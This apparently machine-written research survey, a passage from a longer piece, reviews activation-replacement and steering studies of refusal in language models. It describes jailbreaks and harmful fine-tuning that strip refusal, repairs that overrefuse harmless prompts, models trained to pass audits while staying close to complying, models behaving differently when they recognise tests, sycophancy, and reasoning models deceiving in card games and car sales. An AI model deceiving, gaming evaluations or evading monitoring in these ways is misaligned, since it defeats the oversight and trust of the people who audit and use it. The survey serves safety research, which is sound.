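| Plain request | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| Jailbreak | 2 | 1 | 1 | Complies |
| Jailbreak with harm restored | 3 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Jailbreak with context restored | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refuses |

Restoring either signal is enough to stop the jailbreak, so there are two smallest sets, each with one change. One suggests that the model failed to recognise the harm, and the other suggests that the context misled it. Each leaves out half of the cause, because the jailbreak had to alter both signals to succeed. LOCA would report whichever change it estimated to be more helpful. It also chooses each change without considering later ones, so it may miss a smaller set.

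To test whether a suspected change is enough by itself to cause a jailbreak, researchers can run the replacement in reverse, copying the change from the jailbroken run into the plain one. In the example, neither change alone would stop the refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* includes such tests, and the effects were smaller in reverse. Copying the three heads' outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, compared with a 56.2-point reduction in the other direction. For a group of heads linked to the closing instructions, the effect was 1.2 points in reverse and 29.5 points in the original direction. Those heads helped the jailbreak when the rest of it was present but had almost no effect by themselves.

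Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that a direction computed from one class of jailbreak could make very different classes less effective. They suggest that the classes may share a mechanism, possibly a weaker perception of harm. Chua and colleagues, however, found that persona jailbreaks left the harm signal intact and reworded requests suppressed it. These findings can both be true because one edit can restore refusals that were lost for different reasons. In the example, adding one unit to the harm signal would stop both the original jailbreak and one that left harm at 3 and only added two units of harmless context.

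## Can the findings be used to protect, repair or audit a model?

The place where a replacement works is not necessarily the place to defend or edit, and researchers had already found it an unreliable guide for factual knowledge. For example, if writing an intact model's states into a damaged one restores refusal from layer 17 onwards, it does not follow that a developer could keep the model safe by protecting layers 0 to 17 from further training.

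### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where their editing method, ROME, should edit facts. ROME rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP in an early or middle layer, where tracing had shown the largest effects on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around each of the model's 28 layers. They then measured how well ROME could replace each fact with a false one by editing each layer.

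For many facts, recovery was strongest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between recovery and editing success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

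This result is partly due to ROME's average score being above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

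The researchers' explanation is that tracing shows which states carry a fact during a normal run, while an edit only has to change what the model finally writes. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a change in one layer can override what several others have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The mismatch between causal tracing and editing success does not appear in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, causal tracing results and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing still worked well past the layers that tracing had identified.

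A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behavior it changes is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given place in a model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as aligning the whole model.

### Where refusal comes back after harmful fine-tuning

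Lee and colleagues tested the same inference on refusal. They fine-tuned six chat models from four families on small sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before fine-tuning, the models refused 91% to 100% of a standard set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, they refused at most 6%.

The damaged models' hidden states still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers trained a probe on each intact model and applied it unchanged to the damaged one. They evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, the AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995. A classifier given only the words of the prompts reached about 0.84, and the probe did better in 67 of the 72. Base models that had never had safety training separated the prompts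 almost as well as their chat versions, so little of the separation can come from safety training.

Such a probe would still have been unreliable as an alarm, because fine-tuning shifted all the scores and the original cut-off between harmful and harmless prompts no longer fitted. In 49 of the 72 cases, that cut-off classified at most 60% of prompts correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Resetting it with harmless prompts helped in many cases but made some worse.

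The team then used lockstep replacement to find the transition depth, the first depth at which the intact model's states restored at least half of the recoverable refusal. Recovery rose abruptly with depth. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal rates were 0% to 5% with replacement at layer 12, 77% to 91% at layer 15, and 90% to 93% at layer 18. In the six models, the transition came between 47% and 81% of the way through the network.

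States from a harmless prompt restored refusal in at most 10% of cases, so the replacement didn't work just by disrupting the damaged model. At layer 18, states from a different harmful prompt restored refusal in 47% to 55% of cases, compared with 90% to 95% for states from the matching prompt, so recovery in the middle layers depended partly on the particular request. By layer 27, the two worked almost equally well.

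### Freezing the layers that replacement found

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could try to protect it by freezing every layer up to the transition depth, so that training changes only the layers above. Lee and colleagues repeated the harmful fine-tuning with those layers frozen, again using 100 examples. The table gives the range over three training runs. Llama-Guard judged which replies were unsafe.

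| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals after training | Unsafe replies, nothing frozen | Unsafe replies, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
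| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing did not preserve refusal in any of the six models, but it made the replies less harmful. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network reduced harm much less. In the frozen runs, 30% of replies contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama-Guard, compared with 7% in the unrestricted runs. Most of these replies were fluent and included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing would therefore give some benefit to a provider that cares mainly about harmful content, but far too little to rely on.

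The researchers also froze the "safety layers" that an earlier study had published for four models. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, about the same as when they froze an equally wide block of layers elsewhere. The earlier study had tested this defence with backdoored and ordinary training data, which may explain its better results.

Even a far stricter freeze, which left only the last layer trainable, failed in four models, where refusal rates ended at 13% or less. The other two, both OLMo models, kept refusal rates of 66% to 73% (7B) and 90% to 96% (13B).

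### Why both results can be true

After the failed defence, Lee and colleagues ran lockstep replacement again on the newly damaged models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. (They had chosen layer 17 as the boundary because it was the average in an earlier set of runs.)

The transition had to move up somewhat, because the frozen layers are identical in the two models. Writing an intact state into any of them changes nothing, so recovery can begin only above the boundary. It could have begun at layer 18, but it stayed near zero for several more layers. The jump was smaller in the other models, two layers above the boundary in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B and between two and nine in the rest. Freezing Llama only up to layer 5, well below the original transition, left the transition at layer 15.

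Replacing states in the other direction supports the same account. When the researchers wrote states from the restricted Llama model into the intact one at layers 28 to 31, the refusal rate fell from at least 93% to zero. States from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the rate at 70% to 85%.

Protecting the part of a model that drives refusal may not preserve refusal, even if that part was located correctly. As an invented example, suppose the early layers compute a number a, the late layers multiply it by b, and the model refuses if the result is above 1. Harmful training can lower the result by reducing either a or b, so if only the early layers are protected, it can still reduce b.

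| Model | a | b | Result | Result with the intact a written in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 1 | 2 (refuses) | 2 (refuses) |
| Trained with nothing frozen | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 (complies) | 1.8 (refuses) |
| Trained with early layers frozen | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 (complies) | 0.4 (complies) |

The replacement in the second row correctly locates most of the damage in the early layers and shows that the late layers of that model can still turn an intact state into a refusal. It does not show what training would have done to the late layers if it had been unable to change the early ones. In the third row, training has damaged b instead, and only a replacement after the late layers would restore refusal.

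Llama behaved similarly. Unrestricted training also changed layers 18 to 31, but they could still produce a refusal when they received intact states. When the researchers froze layers 0 to 17, refusal failed in the later layers instead. As they froze more of the network, the average change to each set of trainable weights rose to 1.57 times that in the unrestricted run.

### When freezing helps

Freezing works better when training includes only a few harmful examples. With five, unrestricted training cut Llama's refusal rate to at most 5%, while freezing layers 0 to 17 kept it between 91% and 96%. Freezing the last 18 layers instead kept it at only 16% to 24%, so the effect depended on which layers were frozen. Freezing layers 0 to 17 still worked with ten examples but failed with 25.

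OLMo-2-7B kept a refusal rate of at least 95% with 25 harmful examples. With the same number of examples, freezing only partly preserved refusal in Tulu (21% to 52%) and Qwen (33% to 60%). In Yi, freezing either end of the network helped about equally, so the result doesn't support the chosen location. Freezing could not be tested in OLMo-2-13B because a few examples did not remove its refusals even without freezing.

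In a more realistic case, a customer's training data contains some harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples for an ordinary task and varied the share that was harmful. When 5% were harmful, freezing kept refusal at 74% to 92%, compared with 0% to 10% without it, and the model still learned most of the task. At 15%, refusal fell to between 8% and 14% even with freezing. Accidental harmful data may stay below that level, but an attacker can deliberately include more.

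### Repairing the weights

A developer might retrain only the located layers to correct a fault, instead of protecting them. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried this in *Human Interventions as Labels* on a fault unrelated to refusal. Their models acted as assistants in a small workspace and often asked which item the user meant even when only one fitted the request. Moving the final prompt state along a single direction made the models act directly in 72% to 100% of held-out cases. Random directions almost never did, although the researchers tested them with a weaker edit.

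The located layers were therefore good places to change the decision during a run, but they were not always the best layers to train. In Qwen2.5-3B, training only the layers around the located site fixed the fault in all three repetitions, while training every layer also suppressed questions the model should have asked. Training every layer worked better in three of the other four models, and in the fourth, local training passed or failed depending on the run. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules in advance for predicting which models would suit local training, and both failed.

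Lee's team tried to repair harmful fine-tuning without retraining. Fine-tuning adds a change to each weight matrix, and a standard decomposition splits that change into components ordered by size. Removing the two largest components restored the refusal rate to between 76% and 100% in four models. Removing two random components never raised it above 26%, but those components were also smaller, so size may explain part of the difference.

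This repair was also fragile. It became much less effective on Llama after longer training, even though that training wasn't designed to defeat it, and it restored nothing against an attacker who knew about the repair.

From these failures, Lee and colleagues drew five checks for any defence that starts from a located region:

1. **Tell the attacker about it.** Both freezing and component removal ended with refusal at or near zero when the attacker could adapt.
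2. **Report the range in which it works.** A freeze that holds at five harmful examples and fails at 100 needs both numbers.
3. **Count refusals of harmless requests.** Adding the refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model restored refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.
4. **Compare it with a matched control.** One published style of repair, which filters the change in the weights, did no better against adaptive attackers than shrinking the whole change by the same amount.
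5. **Give the defender a warning sign.** A detector based on the shape of the weight change flagged only three of 14 cases in which removing two components had failed.

In the tests behind this list, all the harmful training used one dataset and at most 100 examples, and the adaptive attacks on the repair used only Llama. A defence that failed in these tests could conceivably work under other conditions, but its developers would have to show that.

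### Repairing a single failure

The third check matters most for repairs that act on hidden states while the model runs. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) applies this check by testing whether a repair corrects one known failure or just makes the model refuse anything similar.

The researchers began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and kept 15,314 after manual filtering. Eight open models answered each prompt. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, found 6,380 replies that were both unsafe and responsive to the request. The researchers ranked these by harmfulness, reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand and kept 50 per model. The 400 failures are specific to the models that produced them, because a model that already refuses a prompt needs no repair for that prompt.

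For each failure, a language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Five were harmless requests with the same structure as the original, and five were harmless requests that reused its alarming words. Two scores summarise the result:

- The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score is the share of the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants that the repaired model refuses.
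- The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score is the share of the ten harmless neighbours that it does not refuse.

The four repairs that Canesse and colleagues tested are all forms of steering, although they call them activation patching. Steering is more practical here because replacing a hidden state requires a source run that already refuses, and a deployed system doesn't have one for each new prompt.

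AST adds a fixed refusal direction on every prompt. CAST adds the same direction only when an earlier state resembles those of harmful prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two directions for each prompt. AlphaSteer computes its vector from the current state and is designed to keep that vector close to zero for harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the correction score, then the preservation score, both rounded to the nearest percent.

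| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40 / 99 | 32 / 99 | 31 / 97 | 18 / 99 |
| AlphaSteer | 93 / 94 | 73 / 96 | 88 / 74 | 66 / 95 |
| AdaSteer | 88 / 84 | 77 / 96 | 89 / 65 | 88 / 87 |
| AST | 96 / 67 | 90 / 63 | 88 / 48 | 87 / 28 |
| CAST | 83 / 82 | 68 / 91 | 82 / 71 | 59 / 77 |

All four methods made the models refuse many more harmful variants, but they differed greatly in how many harmless neighbours they also refused. On Gemma, AST and AdaSteer had almost the same correction score, but AST refused about 72% of the harmless neighbours and AdaSteer about 13%, a difference that testing only harmful requests would have missed.

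AlphaSteer's mistakes on Llama were mostly refusals of harmless prompts that shared the harmful prompt's structure, while CAST on Gemma did worse on harmless prompts that shared the harmful prompt's vocabulary.

A general ability test can miss this damage. Canesse and colleagues also tested the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. With CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, while its preservation score fell by 26.3. On Mistral, by contrast, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer left the preservation score within about three points of the original but cut the MMLU score by 10.3 and 11.9 points, respectively. The preservation score depends only on whether the model refuses, so a worse answer to a harmless question still counts as preserved.

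The ranking of the methods depends on the model. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, AlphaSteer had the highest correction score and the lowest preservation score (79.7 and 74.8), while AST corrected much less but preserved much more (62.5 and 94.5). These differences may partly come from how the researchers tuned each method, because a stronger intervention usually increases correction but also causes more unnecessary refusals. The scores seem fairly reliable. WildGuard agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92.6% of 202 replies, and neighbours written by a different language model gave the same overall ranking.

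### Auditing a model that refuses

An auditor usually tests a model by sending it harmful requests and checking that it refuses. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could pass such tests and still be very close to complying. They trained three small models, which they call dissociated models, to behave like the safe originals in ordinary use but to comply after a small change to their hidden states. The table shows the share of harmful replies, first for the original and then for the dissociated version.

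| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Simple jailbreaks | 7% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 20% / 27% |
| Targeted change to one middle layer's states | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Random change of the same size | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |

On direct requests, the dissociated models looked slightly safer than the originals. The jailbreak results varied in direction by model, and with only 15 prompts, even the largest gap could have been due to chance. The targeted changes clearly separated the models, although Qwen's original was already easy to push into complying.

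To test whether the hidden states alone could cause harmful replies, the researchers then recorded a dissociated model's states at one middle layer and wrote them into the original model at every position of the prompt. On 60 held-out requests, harmful replies rose from 0% to 17% in Gemma, from 2% to 55% in Llama and from 13% to 43% in Qwen. Nearly all the replies were fluent, so the replacement hadn't simply broken the model. The original model's later layers could evidently turn these states into harmful answers.

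The control in this experiment copied the original model's own states back into it, so it can't rule out that states from any fine-tuned version would weaken refusal somewhat. A stricter control would have used states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data, as Lee's experiment on Llama did.

Jiang and colleagues also report that a probe could not distinguish the dissociated models from the originals. This is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because the probe was trained to separate refusals from harmful answers using the states at the words of a reply. Those texts are so different that it would probably do well on almost any model. At the last token of the prompt, the dissociated models' middle-layer states lay almost exactly where an openly harmful model's did. An auditor who compared the original and dissociated models there might have noticed a change without altering any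 state. But the researchers needed the openly harmful model to find the direction that revealed the change, and an auditor wouldn't normally have such a model.

The weakness also helped attackers who can't edit hidden states. An automated search for jailbreak text succeeded on 13 of 25 requests against the dissociated Llama model, compared with four against the original. Harmful fine-tuning broke all three dissociated models faster than the originals.

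Jiang's team built these models to prove that the gap can exist, so they can't be used to estimate how often it arises in practice. The team also audited five released models with seven to nine billion parameters. One had already lost its safety training and gave harmful replies to 73% of direct requests. Of the other four, only Qwen2.5-7B gave more harmful replies under a targeted push than under a random one (16 of 60 requests versus eight). A version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist attacks on its hidden states gave no harmful replies under any of the changes.

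## Do the results hold for other kinds of model and other safety decisions?

Most replacement experiments on refusal used open-weight text models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. These models usually had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, although a few were larger, such as the 72-billion-parameter model that Arditi's team tested. Outsiders can only send prompts to the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and read the replies. They can't record or overwrite hidden states, so only the developers can test directly whether the findings apply to these models.

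### Interventions by a frontier developer

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, a report on how the company tested it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, was the first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. One concern was that the model might behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested. To check this, researchers subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from the model's hidden states. The model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a LessWrong post.

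Anthropic ran similar audits on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour rose modestly and others changed little, according to results the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

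The evidence on test awareness comes from steering and reading hidden states. Like other steering results, this evidence doesn't show how the model acts when it treats a task as real. A replacement experiment would record hidden states from a task the model treats as real and write them into the model during a closely matched test.

Anthropic also steered with emotion directions for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It computed the directions from stories about characters who feel particular emotions. Steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them, according to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*.

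In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use methods such as altered prompts and steering vectors to limit Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. After heavy criticism, it reversed the decision within 48 hours, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Do images and text share safety neurons?

A vision-language model converts an image into vectors and processes them in the same layers as the text. Such models sometimes comply with a harmful request that arrives partly through an image, even though they would refuse it as text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the neurons behind refusal in ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They use "neuron" for a single number that a layer's attention or MLP part computes. Their search had three stages:

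1. Probes compared harmful requests that the model refused with safe requests that it answered. This narrowed about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates per model.
2. The researchers replaced a candidate's value with its average on safe requests, and measured how much this lowered the probability of a refusing first word on 250 harmful requests. They did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread over the layers in the same proportions.
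3. They held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the whole search twice, to find backups.

To pass the second stage, a neuron had to stand out from the controls on the score

Z = (neuron's average effect − controls' average effect) / controls' standard deviation

after a correction for testing many neurons. If the controls lowered the refusal probability by 0.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, a neuron that lowered it by 0.9 points would score 4.

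The search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. The first round found only 38% to 78% of them, and repeating the search found the rest. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

To test images, the researchers paired each of 2,417 harmful pictures with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. The search found between zero and nine neurons per model. It found none in Gemma-4-31B, although that model refused more than 90% of these prompts. It also found none in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but that model refused only 5.7%, so there were few refusals to explain.

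The researchers then held each whole set of neurons at its safe averages. The table shows the average change in refusals, in percentage points.

| Neurons replaced | Harmful text request | Neutral question with harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| Found with text | −43 | −20 |
| Found with images | +1 | +5 |

Safety neurons found with text also support refusals of harmful images, while those found with images have no consistent effect on text or image requests. However, the comparison favours text because it used up to 130 text neurons but at most nine image neurons. The image neurons also seem tied to the pictures used to find them. Replacing one neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B cut refusals by 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collection but had no effect on pictures from another collection.

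Some of the text neurons may control the wording of a refusal more than the decision, because the search for them used only the first words of responses. To check this, Li and colleagues measured the fall in refusals in two ways, using GPT-4o and using a search for standard refusal phrases, and divided the first result by the second. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models. At the low end, the models had mostly stopped using the standard phrases but still refused.

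The paper also claims that text safety lies in about five directions and visual safety in at least 50. The evidence for this is weaker. The researchers found the directions that best separated harmful from safe states at one layer, removed increasing numbers of them, and compared the effect with removing random directions. These are the changes in refusals for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in points:

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Images | Images, random |
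|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The text effect levels off after five directions, but it is so small that there is little to attribute to particular directions. For images, one direction produces more than half of the largest effect. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the image effect is 25 points with one direction and 28 with 50, so most of the apparent growth also occurs with random directions. In this model, the results fit one strong visual direction at least as well as a visual mechanism spread across many directions.

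### The same words in a different voice

Speech allows an unusually clean comparison, because the delivery of a harmful request can change while its words stay the same. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, played 95 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio. The model gave harmful answers to four when a synthetic voice read them neutrally, and to 38 when the same voice sounded panicked.

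Qian and Li then patched one of 784 attention heads, chosen because its output distinguished harmful replies from refusals and also changed with the panicked delivery. On held-out examples, restoring the head's benign output reduced harmful replies. Inserting a random state changed little, and moving the output halfway to the benign one had an intermediate effect. The researchers give no effect sizes and describe this analysis of one audio model as a source of hypotheses. The evidence for a mechanism is still much weaker for audio than for text.

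### Replacement inside a safety classifier

Many developers also run a separate classifier that labels each request safe or unsafe. Some write out their reasoning first, which is slow. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a faster classifier built from Llama-3.1-8B. It appends 32 special tokens to the request and processes them all in a single pass. Training pushes the hidden states of eight tokens towards a harmless reading of the request, those of another eight towards a harmful reading, and those of the last 16 towards a comparison of the two.

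To test whether the classifier uses these states, the researchers replaced them at all 32 tokens, at the input of every layer, with states from another request of similar length that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier's confidence in the right label rose on average when the two requests had the same label and generally fell when the labels differed.

Swapping hidden states between requests with the same label is a good control. If any hidden state from another request disrupted the classifier, confidence should have fallen here too. It rose instead, probably because of how the source requests were chosen. The classifier had labelled all of them correctly but some of the targets incorrectly, so the swap could correct mistakes.

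This experiment shows that the 32 states influence the label, but not that each group performs the function it was trained for. Islam and colleagues replaced all three groups together, so the last 16 tokens alone could cause the whole effect. Swapping one group at a time would test this. The classifier can also turn its states back into written reasoning on demand, so a stronger test would check whether a swap changes that text along with the label.

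### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is mistaken. As with jailbreaks, the question is whether the model fails to detect the problem or detects it and goes along anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

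Pandey first ranked attention heads by how much their outputs differed between prompts in which the user's belief was wrong and prompts in which it was right. Pandey then ranked the heads by how much their outputs differed between false and true statements, with no user opinion involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the model.

Pandey then set the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, which raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%. Accuracy at judging facts barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. The heads were therefore necessary for resisting the user but not for judging the facts. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy also stayed the same, but at 50%, which is about what guessing would give on a true-or-false task.

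Replacement gave similar results. In Microsoft's Phi-4, inserting the shared heads' outputs from a contrasting run recovered 90% to 102% of the gap between the runs, while inserting other heads' outputs recovered almost none of it. In models with 70 billion parameters, the shared heads were also sufficient, and random heads had little effect. But overwriting the shared heads' outputs with averages no longer showed them to be necessary, which Pandey attributes to redundancy.

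Some of Pandey's most striking figures are ratios of the average recovery from shared heads to the average recovery from other heads. These ratios are hard to interpret because they become very large when the other heads recover almost nothing, even if the shared heads recover only a little. In Llama-3.3-70B, the ratio was 6 when the model followed an instruction to lie and 2,248 for sycophancy.

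The title's claim also goes slightly beyond the main evidence. The head rankings average over all prompts with a mistaken user, and Gemma-2-2B resisted the user in most of them, so an error signal in the average could come mainly from those prompts. Ranking the heads using only the prompts where the model gave in would test the claim more directly.

In seven models, the attention heads that mattered for sycophancy overlapped by 25% to 74% with those that mattered for instructed lying. The 2023 work had already studied instructed lying in Llama-2. *Representations in Motion* (2026) also patched heads one at a time while the model lied, and found the strongest effects in layers 13 to 15.

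### When a decision forms over many tokens

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what replacing a hidden state can test. The first word usually begins the reasoning, so a refusal score based on that word may be a poor measure of the decision. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may not contain the decision, because the model may not decide until hundreds of tokens later. Each sentence the model writes also becomes part of its input, so earlier text can still affect later tokens after researchers overwrite one hidden state.

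Reading a model's reasoning can't fully replace intervening on its hidden states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the company's best models at controlling the content of its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The most detailed replacement study of a decision that forms during reasoning concerns deception. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, placed four open reasoning models in five situations where deception would pay:

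- bluffing in a card game
- guiding someone through a maze for a fee per instruction
- recommending investments on commission
- selling a used car with hidden defects
- negotiating a job offer

No prompt told the models to deceive. The researchers could label each outcome automatically because they knew the hidden facts, such as which cards the model had really played. This made the labels consistent but sometimes crude. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counted as deceptive, even if the model had just made a mistake.

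To find where a model committed itself, they kept its reasoning up to a chosen sentence and had it continue 50 times from there. The share of deceptive continuations estimates how likely deception is at that point. The change that sentence k brings is

Δ(k) = p(deception after k sentences) − p(deception after k − 1 sentences)

If 10 of 50 continuations were deceptive before a sentence and 35 of 50 after it, then Δ = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The researchers called a sentence a deceptive commitment if Δ was above 0.3. With 50 samples, the standard error is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07 for each share and at most 0.1 for the difference between two shares, so the threshold is about three standard errors.

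| Model | Deceptive runs with a sharp commitment | Average position in the reasoning | Heads later replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 32 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 8 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 128 |

On average, sharp commitments came a little after the middle of the reasoning. But in three of the four models, most deceptive runs had no sharp commitment. In those runs, deception may have been likely from the start or become likely gradually, and an experiment that looks for one decisive sentence would miss it.

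The researchers started from the reasoning just before a commitment and took two next sentences the model had produced from that point, one deceptive and one honest. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence while replacing selected heads' outputs with those from the honest sentence. They then measured how probable the deceptive sentence remained, averaged per token.

The researchers chose the heads using only the card game. Replacing those heads' outputs with honest ones lowered the probability by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card games, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four situations. Replacing the outputs of random heads usually had an effect below 15%, although it reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences lowered the probability less than the honest outputs did in every model. A fourth control, which added an average deceptive direction, had effects of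 1.1% to 21.1% in most models but 50.6% in GPT-OSS-20B outside the card game. The evidence that honest content caused the effect is therefore weakest for that model.

Making a deceptive sentence less probable doesn't necessarily make the model more honest, because the model could still deceive in other words. The honest outputs also come from a competing continuation of the same text, so they may favour that continuation's wording as well as its honesty. A useful control would take the outputs from a second deceptive sentence that follows the same reasoning. If those lowered the first sentence's probability just as much, the effect would have little to do with honesty.

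Merrill and Srivastava did test behaviour, but they used steering. In R1-Distill Qwen-7B, they added an honest-minus-deceptive direction at the selected heads for the next 50 tokens, and deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They note that the model could commit to deception again after the steering stopped, so stronger or longer steering might have a larger effect. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) also used steering to study deception in reasoning models.

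The vision-language study hints that reasoning changes the role of refusal neurons. It tested Qwen3.5-9B and a version that thinks before answering. Replacing the text safety neurons cut refusals of harmful text requests by 8 points in the ordinary version and 40 in the thinking version. For harmful images, the cuts were 33 points in the ordinary version and 9 in the thinking version. The researchers selected different neurons in each version, so reasoning may not fully explain these differences.

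Researchers could study refusal with designs from two studies outside safety. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) takes two runs of the same prompt, one that ends in a correct answer and one that ends in a false one, and copies a single state between them at a chosen layer and step of the reply. Applying this design to a request that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would let researchers compare the two outcomes without changing the prompt. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies states from a run with written reasoning into the last prompt position of a run that must answer immediately. Copying states from each sentence of a refusing model's reasoning in this way would show when they first become sufficient to produce a refusal without the written reasoning.
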